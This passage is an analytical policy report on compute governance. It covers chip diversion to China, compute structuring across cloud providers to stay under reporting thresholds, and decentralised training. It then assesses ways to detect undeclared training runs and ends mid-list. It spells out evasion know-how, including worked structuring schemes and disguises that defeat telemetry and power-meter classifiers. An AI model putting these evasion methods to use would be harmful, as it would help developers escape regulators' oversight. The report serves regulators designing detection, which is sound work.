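Nvidia has long played down the problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, a claim disproved five months later by Hsu's guilty plea. Huang also noted that Nvidia's largest systems weigh nearly two tons. That weight does little to prevent diversion, since freight companies routinely move heavy servers and most of the prosecutions concern ordinary commercial shipping.

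Nvidia has more recently offered a narrower defence, telling CRN after the Thai case that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us". This may well be true, but it concerns only Nvidia's own sales. Hsu ordered from Lenovo, and the largest alleged scheme involved servers from Super Micro. Nvidia's checks on its direct customers can't show where a server goes after two or three resales.

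Nvidia has also argued that data centres built from smuggled parts make no technical or economic sense, because the company doesn't support or repair them. Poor support probably reduces utilisation. But even if utilisation fell by half, to 20%, the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate could still complete about 41 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year.

The median estimate of diverted chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, is about 4% of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's supply. The small global share supports Nvidia's view that nearly all its products go to legitimate customers. Even if enforcement had stopped 90% of these chips, the remaining 66,000 H100-equivalents could complete eight training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year.

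Opponents of the controls also argue that a ban creates a black market, and that lawful sales would draw customers away from smugglers and give officials accurate records. This is plausible for chips the United States will license. But the licensing policy for China stops at 21,000 TPP, and a B200 has about 36,000, so buyers who want the fastest chips would still have a reason to smuggle them. The estimates can't be used to test the argument, because they end in 2025 and BIS adopted its current licensing policy for chips such as the H200 only in January 2026. China's own import limits have also kept most of the approved chips out of the mainland, so there have been too few lawful sales to show whether they would replace the black market.

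## Runs divided among several providers or sites

A training run divided among several cloud providers can go unreported even if every record is accurate, because no single provider handles enough of it to have a duty to report. This differs from diversion, which depends on false records.

### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means dividing a workload among accounts or providers so that no part reaches the reporting threshold. The parts may run at the same time or one after another. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares it with structuring in finance, where people break up a large transaction to avoid reports meant to expose money laundering and tax evasion. A US bank has to report a cash deposit of more than $10,000, so someone with $50,000 might make six smaller deposits to avoid the report. US law makes this a crime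 even if the money was earned legally. It also requires banks to add up the cash a customer deposits in a day and to report patterns that look like structuring.

Suppose a law required cloud providers to report any customer who used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer plans a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the limit, and divides it equally among twelve providers. Each provider performs about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit, so none of them reports. At the prices and speeds used so far, each would rent out about 2,700 H100s for 90 days and earn about $16 million. Each provider would know it had a large customer, but it could not tell from the account that the customer was also using eleven other providers.

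The developer's own legal duties still cover the whole run. The November 2026 export rule would also cover this example if the customer were Chinese and the chips were abroad, because each provider's 2,700 chips are more than three times the rule's limit for one data centre or group of linked data centres.

The same pattern of accounts can be innocent. Developers use several providers to get a better price, or because no single provider has enough chips available. Officials who found the twelve accounts would still have to ask why the developer had divided the work.

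### Why dividing a run used to be costly

Developers usually train a large model on many groups of chips at once. Each group has a copy of the model, processes different text and calculates how the parameters should change. The groups then average their results and update every copy before starting the next batch.

Dividing a training run among sites requires a great deal of communication. Inside a data centre, the network can carry up to 3.2 trillion bits per second between servers. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) reports at most 0.5 to 4 billion bits per second between sites on different continents, roughly a thousandth as much. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates, as an extreme case, that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years if the sites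 exchanged results after every batch over home internet connections.

Tight synchronisation also lets one broken or slow chip hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, simulated this for 2.4 million chips. A conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue did useful work only 40% of the time, compared with 86% for a system of sixteen independent groups. The paper's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

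Low-communication training lets each group work alone for many batches and then share only the total change in its parameters. In the simplest version, if one group has raised a parameter from 1.00 to 1.06 and another to 1.02, both continue from the average, 1.04. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, could reduce communication up to 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

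The method still wastes some computation, because the copies of the model diverge while the groups train separately. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single site to produce an equally good model.

On the same trend, the twelve providers in the example would need about 1.6 times as much compute to match a model trained at one site with 10²⁶ FLOP. The rental bill would rise from $197 million to about $320 million. Each provider's share would rise to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the limit, so all twelve would have to report. The developer could add more providers, but would lose more efficiency.

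### The public record

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) recommend separating two terms that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates work at several distant sites. In decentralised training, a community of contributors supplies the chips without central coordination. In practice, "decentralised training" also covers projects with an organiser, since no project had achieved full decentralisation when the paper was written.

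Large companies already use distributed training, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Kryś and colleagues name OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples. Nvidia trained its Nemotron-4 340B model in two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, using 3,072 chips, and kept more than 96% of the speed it had achieved at one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could span a dozen sites, although Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

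A reporting rule that applies to the developer covers a training run however many sites it uses, but a rule that applies to one cluster may not cover a run divided among several. For instance, the condition for foreign cloud customers in Executive Order 14110 counted only machines in a single data centre.

Google has since shown that distributed training can work over much slower links. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 billion bits per second, which existing links between data centres can provide. In separate tests on Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. Google also combined two generations of its chips in one run without losing quality.

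The best-known early decentralised model is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners completed in late 2024. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. Thirty independent providers contributed chips from five countries, with up to 112 H100s running at once. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the sites trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent one to seven minutes exchanging updates. The chips were busy 83% of the time when the sites were on different continents, and 96% when they were all in the United States.

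In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (March 2026) describe training a much larger model, with 72.7 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. By the formula C = 6ND, that took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. INTELLECT-1's organisers had approved each contributor, but anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could join Covenant-72B. Software tested whether each contribution improved the model and chose which ones to use. A cloud company renting eight chips to one of these contributors would have seen only a very small customer.

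Covenant-72B is roughly as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, while Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, and the two models were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decentralised training. But Covenant-72B shows that a decentralised project can now produce a competent model of this size. INTELLECT-1, which scored 32.7% on MMLU, did not show this.

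The table compares these runs with the main legal thresholds. It also includes Consilience 40B, a decentralised model from the start-up Nous Research, and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained conventionally.

| Model | Training compute | Share of the EU threshold (10²⁵) | Share of the American threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.9% | 0.3% |
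| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 380% | 38% |

In 90 days, about 160 H100s in one data centre could have performed as many operations as the whole Covenant-72B run, for less than $1 million in rent. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest completed decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.

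Epoch AI also found that decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. They could reach a legal threshold much sooner, because the threshold is fixed while the frontier moves. If the largest decentralised run grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, it would cross the EU threshold around March 2027 and the American one around the end of that year.

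That pace may be too fast. Compute rose only eightfold in the about 15 months between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, or roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, the dates would be early 2028 and mid-2029.

Growth also depends on how many people contribute chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, in which people lent their computers for protein research. Epoch AI calculates that a network with its peak speed could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to cross the EU threshold but not the American one. A network that cost as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could perform 3 × 10²⁷. But Bitcoin pays its contributors, and a training project would need a comparable reward to attract that much equipment. Covenant-72B's organisers had to extend their training schedule because fewer contributors took part than planned.

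None of these decentralised projects was run in secret. A public dashboard showed INTELLECT-1's progress, and the organisers of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B published the finished models. The projects are evidence that independent providers can train a model together, but not that anyone has done so to avoid reporting.

### The dispute over thresholds

The policy writer Dean Ball argued in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an autumn 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional, that dividing runs among facilities could undermine thresholds. Checking every cloud customer's identity would be very burdensome, so lawmakers limit the checks to customers above a certain amount of compute. Ball objects that anyone who wants to avoid the checks then knows how much to use at each facility.

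He also expected the technique to improve because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it. Large companies need more electricity than one site can supply, universities want to pool their few chips, and Chinese developers face export controls. He wasn't very worried that OpenAI or another leading company would hide its runs, but he asked what would happen if "some other actor" did.

Ball acknowledged open questions, including whether a developer could divide a run among data centres with different owners or use different types of chip. INTELLECT-1 was later trained across data centres with different owners, and Google has used different types of chip in a run. These results strengthen his argument, although both runs used far less compute than one near a legal threshold.

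Compute policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz took the opposite view in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They said that only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity for a frontier run, even across several sites, so a government could monitor them all. If a run were divided among cloud providers, a programme for sharing their records could reveal it. They added that a hidden network of data centres would be expensive to build, and that officials could easily see the fibre-optic construction needed to connect it.

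The point about ownership is convincing for the largest runs but less so for a run just above a threshold. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs less than 1% of the AI chips held outside the five largest American owners, and many smaller companies could supply part of that. The argument about fibre is also weaker now that Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model over existing connections. But larger models have more parameters to exchange, so the same links may not be enough for a frontier model.

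Cost is a better defence, because low-communication training lets a developer use chips in more places but doesn't reduce the number of operations needed, and usually increases it. Kryś and colleagues add that leading companies can adopt any improvement themselves and will still have far more chips. Epoch AI thinks that bandwidth won't prevent decentralised training at frontier scale, but doubts that developers using this approach will assemble enough compute to catch up this decade. A group that wants to match the best models therefore gains little by dividing its work among small sites, but a rich developer whose main aim is to avoid reporting might accept the extra cost.

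Rahman (2026) modelled distributed training in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that hardware split into groups below proposed registration limits could carry out training runs that cross existing compute thresholds, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. The model extrapolates from experiments on AI systems with at most 16 billion parameters, and its exact results become very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. Covenant-72B, the largest published run with this family of methods, used about 5% of the compute needed to reach the lower of the two legal thresholds.

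Reinforcement learning could make the cost of dividing a run less of a deterrent. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and the developer adjusts it to favour the successful ones. Separate machines can generate the attempts with little communication. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 groups of machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the model. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of total training compute, developers can divide more of the work cheaply. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that the effects were highly uncertain.

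Ball agrees with Heim and Pilz more than their titles suggest. Ball mainly criticizes a rule applied to each facility separately, while Heim and Pilz assume that providers will share information. Without such sharing, the twelve providers in the earlier example would have nothing to report, however expensive the run was. Kryś and colleagues concluded in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with structuring.

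### What a rule must add up

Seferis and Fist argue that detecting structuring is probably feasible if providers verify their customers, record how much compute each one uses, and report large workloads to one another or to a central body. Providers already collect most of this information for billing and maintenance. To protect privacy, they could send a customer identifier instead of a name, as long as every provider used the same identifier for the same customer.

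The central body also needs reports on amounts well below the legal threshold. Each of the twelve shares in the example is under 10²⁵ FLOP, so a reporting limit at that level would miss them all. If providers report every customer above 10²⁴ FLOP, the central body receives all twelve shares and can add them up to 10²⁶. A developer would then need more than 100 providers to keep every share below the limit. At spring 2026 prices, renting H100s for 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $2 million, so providers still wouldn't have to report small customers.

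Totaling compute by customer requires adding up all of a customer's accounts at all providers. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, which would make this fairly easy. But a provider needs only about 2,700 H100s to host one-twelfth of the run in the example, and many more companies have that many. A reporting system limited to the ten largest providers could miss most of a divided run.

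Compute can be added up by beneficial owner to catch an investor who sets up twelve companies and has each rent from a different provider. Adding it up by customer would give twelve small totals. The 2024 US proposal would have required providers to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a foreign customer or exercised substantial control over it, which could reveal the common owner. It required much less if all the owners were American. An ownership test can also miss a group of backers who each hold a small stake, so the rule needs wording like New York's and Illinois's, which treat people "acting in concert" as one person.

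The legal thresholds apply to the compute used for one model, but providers' records show only how much compute each customer used. A company that trains twenty unrelated models with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each uses 10²⁶ FLOP in total, yet none of its models crosses either main threshold. In a decentralised project, many unrelated customers contribute to one model, which can cross a threshold even though each customer's total is small.

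Only the developer's records, or technical evidence from the chips, can connect the computing work to a particular model. Providers don't normally collect customers' code and data, because that would violate customers' privacy. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that chip makers would need two to four years to build in a way to verify such details without revealing them. Until then, a high compute total can justify asking a customer what it is training, but can't prove that it has trained a model above the threshold.

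If a provider counts each month separately, a customer who spreads 10²⁶ FLOP evenly over a year appears to use about 8 × 10²⁴ a month, the same as each of the twelve shares in the example. The rule therefore has to require providers to add up use over at least as long as a training run might last. Seferis and Fist say that runs typically take about 100 days and assume a maximum of about 18 months. They would consider detection successful if it forced a developer to take three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then. This reasoning fits a developer who wants to keep up with the frontier better than one who only wants a particular dangerous ability, which may be just as harmful three years later.

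Providers also have to report their totals across borders. If six of the twelve providers are in countries that don't take part, the central body counts only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the customer, half the true amount. Seferis and Fist consider this political problem harder than the technical ones, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure. Even if they did, no provider would have records of chips that a developer owns, so a run divided between rented chips and a private cluster would still look smaller than it was.

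## How undeclared training can be found

Cloud providers have no records of runs on a developer's own chips, so a government also needs other ways to find undeclared training. Some methods require a cloud provider's cooperation, some require access to the site, and some require neither. Methods that require less cooperation usually reveal less about what the chips are doing.

Researchers designed many of these methods for proposed international agreements to limit AI training, so their estimates often assume powers that regulators don't have today.

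### Readings from the chips

Nvidia's chips constantly measure their own power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. A cloud provider can record these readings, known as telemetry, without seeing a customer's code or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether these readings are enough to tell training from other work.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while running a finished model takes only the two that compute a prediction. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy for the same number of tokens, and nobody can skip the extra work and still train the model in the usual way. But a monitor doesn't know how many tokens a chip has processed, and a chip that serves many users can also draw a lot of power. Energy use alone can't show whether a chip is training a model, so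 the test combined nine readings and looked at how they changed over time.

Rahman and Tajdari took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop graphics card to the B200. The chips were training a model in 867 of the runs, and in 421 of those the researchers had disguised the training. Another 352 runs used finished models, and 185 did unrelated work such as cryptocurrency mining, video processing and scientific simulation. A classifier, a program that learns to sort data into categories, labelled each 30 seconds of readings as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time, catching 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of everything else.

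Over five rounds, the researchers also invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. The classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy against types of disguise that were not in its training data. Its worst results, 43% to 87%, came against disguises designed by someone who knew how an earlier version worked. It did much better when several chips trained together, catching at least 99.6% of disguised runs. This is encouraging because a run near a legal threshold needs thousands of chips, but the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

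A 3% false-alarm rate matters more when training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large rentals once each, and 50 of them are training a model. At the measured rates, the classifier would flag about 49 of those 50 and about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its alarms would be false. Longer observation could reduce that share. A provider can also make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more training.

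Even a correct alarm doesn't mean a run is reportable, since most training is far below any legal threshold. The provider has to combine the alarm with its billing records to estimate the size of the run. This combination weakens the cloud industry's argument that providers can't tell what their customers are running. It would be less useful for checking the exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 export rule, because companies train those systems too.

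The method works best when someone other than the developer controls the machines. A cloud customer controls its own programs, but the provider runs the underlying system and can read the chips directly. A developer that trains on its own machines controls all the software, so a regulator has no reason to trust the developer's readings. Rahman and Tajdari's results apply in that case only if the chips have built-in protection against false readings.

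### A power meter at the site

An official with access to a site can fit a separate meter to the incoming power cable rather than rely on the owner's readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what such a meter could detect.

When many chips train one model together, their power draw rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange results, in a cycle that lasts about a second. Chips that serve users have no shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. The training cycle speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or networks become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency often misses it. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave research to track the frequency as it drifts.

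In five-minute samples, the tracker detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best fixed-frequency test detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but 23% when it drifted moderately. The tracker needs only a simple meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective hid the training in 73% of five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93% more compute. At the March 2026 rental price, that would raise the cost of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from $197 million to about $380 million.

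These results come from simulated power data, not a real data centre. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the simulation of finished models themselves and have not checked it against real readings. Several ordinary activities can also look like training, such as processing a large batch of documents with a finished model, and some chips' power controls produce a similar rhythm. An alarm therefore shows only that something at the site has a regular cycle, and officials still have to find out what it is.

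Sample length also affects how many false alarms officials must deal with. A day contains 288 five-minute samples, so a 1% false-alarm rate would give an innocent site about three false alarms a day. For the full-day result, Kimpson and colleagues used a stricter test that combines all the samples and is meant to raise a false alarm for only about one innocent site in 1,000.

### Inspections

An inspector can count a site's chips, test whether they work and ask for the records of a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends inspecting suspect sites for undeclared clusters, and checking declared data centres for hidden rooms that could house one. Inspections can find a cluster of any size, but only if officials have a way to identify the right sites.

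In principle, inspections produce few false alarms, because AI chips are easy to recognise once someone opens the server. Missed detections are the greater risk, because replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case could mislead an inspector who counts servers without opening them. Finding the chips also doesn't reveal what their owner has trained on them.

Officials also need a legal right to enter sites. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty under which the United States and China could order "challenge inspections", at random or at a site they suspect. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds that evidence found at one small site could lead inspectors to the rest of a network. No such treaty is in force, and a government is unlikely to admit foreign inspectors to a military data centre without one.

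### Electricity use across the grid

Utilities measure electricity use at millions of buildings and at points further up the network. Officials can use this data to look for undeclared clusters without the owners' cooperation. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates how well this would work across the United States.

The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would let someone own without registering them. With cooling, they draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 average American homes. Parshall concludes that nobody could run such a site unnoticed on a household meter. That leaves commercial and industrial buildings. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts.

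A training site with its own meter would stand out because its power use hardly varies, while most businesses use much less power at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had nearly constant use, and a national model of the building stock suggests that such buildings are far rarer than that. Across the roughly 492,000 US buildings of that size, the model implies about eight false alarms and the sample about 3,700. Inspectors could check these buildings, which would probably include cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and cold stores.

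A site that shares a meter with a larger business is much harder to find. Parshall assumes that a business could hide the chips' load only if it used at least five times as much power as they do. About 235,000 US sites use enough to hide 16 H100s by that standard, but fewer than 1,000 could hide 2,048. Meter data can't show which of these sites has the chips, so inspectors would have to visit some at random. The table gives the number of visits a year needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one of a developer's sites within two years. The number of sites the developer would need is in brackets.

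| Training compute | 16 chips per site | 128 chips per site | 2,048 chips per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 24,112 (13 sites) | 8,239 (2 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,649 (131 sites) | 1,627 (18 sites) | 329 (1 site) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 267 (1,313 sites) | 181 (174 sites) | 77 (12 sites) |

A larger run is easier to find because it needs more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. About 3,000 inspections a year could probably find a run at the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but finding one at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could require almost 30,000, about as many as the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out. If small groups of chips could also be in much larger businesses, the numbers rise to about 6,700 inspections a year for 10²⁶ FLOP and 40,000 for 10²⁵ FLOP.

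The estimates depend on several assumptions:

- **Inspections never fail.** Every visit to a site with hidden chips finds them. If half the visits failed, inspectors would need about twice as many.
- **The run lasts two years.** A developer in more of a hurry needs more sites, which makes each visit more likely to succeed. The number of visits per year therefore stays about the same, although officials have less time.
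- **The chips use 8-bit arithmetic.** In 16-bit format, the developer would need about twice as many sites, and inspectors could make about half as many visits.
- **Officials can trust the data.** The study covers one country whose government can rely on its own utilities. It leaves out sites that generate their own power.
- **A separate system checks known data centres.** The method looks for chips in places that aren't supposed to have any.

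The last assumption is a serious limitation for the private clusters that matter most for compute thresholds. An owner who leases space for 10,000 H100s in a commercial data centre adds 14 megawatts to a site where heavy, constant power use is normal.

Utilities have found illegal loads of a similar size before. In British Columbia, thieves were taking about 850 gigawatt-hours a year for cannabis farms by the early 2010s. Each farm used roughly as much power as 16 H100s. BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and cut the thefts by more than 80%. This comparison worked because the growers were stealing electricity, so it would not reveal a developer who pays the bill. Sacramento's utility instead gave the police lists of customers with high use, and faced a lawsuit over it. Parshall notes that US law protects businesses less than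 homes from this kind of search.

### Satellite images

Anyone can buy satellite images without the consent of the government or company whose site they show. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts recognise an AI data centre by the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They use the number and size of the cooling fans to estimate how much power the computers use, and from that how many chips the site holds. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

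The largest campuses are too large to go unnoticed. Epoch AI lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, as having 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 946 megawatts, and Oracle's Stargate site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has 824. Colossus 2 has the most computing power, equal to 1.1 million H100s, and at 40% utilisation it could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than three days.

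Images also show construction in countries that publish little. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* follows a Chinese campus in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in March 2024 to four working buildings by December 2025. The campus now has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 10²⁶ operations in 24 days. As at Horinger, the images don't show who uses the chips, though Epoch AI speculates that it is ByteDance.

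Smaller sites are harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, based on a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Large data centres often have cooling towers, which are rare on other buildings with as little floor area. At about 1 megawatt, a data centre's cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

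Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is easier than locating it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that images are good for following construction but poor for finding unknown sites or seeing what happens inside them. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or databases, then uses images to measure it. On 3 December 2026, the 96 sites it tracked held an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites, so the remaining computing power isn't necessarily hidden, but it acknowledges that many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing from its data.

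Estimates for known sites also have errors. Actual cooling capacity can be as much as twice or as little as half what Epoch AI's model predicts, although the errors Epoch AI has been able to check were much smaller. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

Images are particularly useful for checking an owner's claims. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was still going up in August. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus site, although its permits covered only 15. A regulator could similarly compare the number of chips a developer declares with the size of its site.

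### People, purchases and payments

Staff can reveal things that no outside measurement shows, such as the size of a run and the purpose of a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, recommends interviewing researchers, data-centre operators, hardware sellers and cooling technicians. It also proposes rewards and protection for whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates intelligence gathered from people as highly feasible and available in less than a year. That rating is the authors' judgement, not a measured detection rate.

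A divided run involves more people. Parshall estimates that a site with 16 chips needs one visit a year from a hardware technician, so 131 sites would keep at least one or two people busy. Electricians, internet suppliers and building staff might also notice the equipment. MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and couldn't hide them all. That fits Parshall's figure of about 34,000 sites for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP under the treaty's limit on memory, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP under the same limit would need only about 300, which makes the argument much weaker.

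Informants can be wrong or have their own motives, and outsiders may be unable to check a claim such as Alexandr Wang's about DeepSeek's H100s. A tip is therefore most useful as a reason to inspect a site or request its records. The tip may also concern a private training run that the developer had no duty to declare.

Purchase records can show the scale of a cluster before it starts running. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to particular companies. They expect officials could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete about 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each in 90 days.

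Sales of specialised data-centre equipment other than chips could point to a site that doesn't appear in chip records, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking the suppliers. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining many such sources of information, as in anti-money-laundering (AML) work. It describes a tool that searches Ukraine's public procurement website to estimate the country's computing capacity. The tool would find only what public bodies buy openly, but combining its results with power, property and import records could reveal sites that no single source identifies.

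Banks can help identify who pays for large amounts of computing. Money-laundering laws already require them to look for payments that don't fit a customer's business, such as a property company's sudden purchase of servers. There would be many false alarms, because cloud companies, investment funds and ordinary businesses also make large payments for computing. A lawful purchase by a known billionaire may not look suspicious. Only two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence, while six include satellites. That seems a poor balance for finding private buyers, because their payments may be easier to identify than their buildings.

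### Which routes each method covers

The table gives our judgment of how well each method would work for the main ways of acquiring compute. We assume that officials have the legal power to use the method in their own country.

| Method | Privately owned cluster | Foreign government's cluster | Chips rented abroad | Diverted chips | Run divided among cloud providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip readings | Weak, as the owner controls them | None without a treaty | Good if the provider shares them | Weak, unless a provider rents them out | Good if every provider takes part |
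| Site meters and inspections | Good once officials know the site | None without a treaty | Depends on the host country | Good if the host country cooperates | One site at a time |
| Grid data | Good for a separate site, weak in a shared data centre | None without a treaty | Weak, as the site is a known data centre | Depends on the destination's utilities | Weak, for the same reason |
| Satellite images | Good above 10 megawatts | Good above 10 megawatts | Show the building, not the customer | Only if the chips end up at one large site | Weak |
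| Staff and informants | Good for large teams | Possible, but difficult | Good if provider staff talk | Good | Better as more people take part |
| Purchase and payment records | Good for size, weak for use | Weak for domestic chips | Can link a customer to a provider | Good for finding intermediaries | Good if officials can combine them |

A private cluster of about 10,000 chips in a leased hall remains difficult to detect, because satellite images show a known data centre and its power use looks normal. The seller, bank, landlord and staff are better sources, but they more often know about the owner and the hardware than about the training run.

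### Combining several chances of detection

A method that usually fails can still be useful if officials have many chances to apply it. If each of n independent opportunities has a probability p of detecting a run, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Parshall estimates the chance of detecting a run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread across 131 small sites. In this estimate, inspectors make 2,649 visits a year, or 5,298 in two years, to 235,000 possible locations, so each of the developer's sites has about a 2.25% chance of being visited. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0225)¹³¹, or 95%. If each visit had only an even chance of finding the chips, the chance of detecting any given site would fall to 1.13%, and the chance of finding at least one would fall to 77%.

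The formula overestimates the chance of detection when the methods share a weakness. Suppose officials have five methods, each with a 30% chance of detecting a run. If the methods are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Now suppose that none of the methods works on 40% of runs, perhaps because a government controls the site, the utility and the staff, and that each method independently has a 50% chance of detecting any other run. Each method still detects 30% of all runs, but the combined chance falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 58%. Adding more methods with the same weakness could never raise it above 60%.

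In the power-meter study, the tracker detected training in 27% of five-minute samples when the most effective disguise was used. If the samples were independent, ten of them (50 minutes) would give a 96% chance of at least one detection. Yet 13% of the runs went undetected by the stricter test for a whole day. A run that was hard to detect in one sample was usually hard to detect in the next, because its basic rhythm stayed the same. A different kind of evidence, such as a purchase record or an inspection, adds more than extra hours of the same measurement.

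How much detection is enough depends on the penalty. Parshall uses a standard result from arms-control theory, which assumes that a developer who is caught pays the penalty and loses the benefit of the run. A developer concerned only with gain and loss will then break the rule if:

P < gain / (gain + penalty)

The maximum fine for a first violation under the three state laws is $1 million. If an undeclared model is worth $200 million to its developer, detection deters only if its probability is above 99.5%. None of these methods comes close to that for a disguised run. With a penalty of $400 million, a probability of one in three would be enough.

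## Choosing rules that cover the gaps

Detection and penalties deter only those who have a duty to report, and most of the large runs described so far would break no reporting rule. Closing these gaps requires new laws. The available designs differ mainly in who must report: the cloud provider, the hardware owner, the chip seller, the developer or the state.

Four cases help to compare them. Each is a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP whose developer keeps the finished model private:

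- An American investor who controls no large business owns 10,000 H100s in a leased hall in Texas and trains on them for almost ten months.
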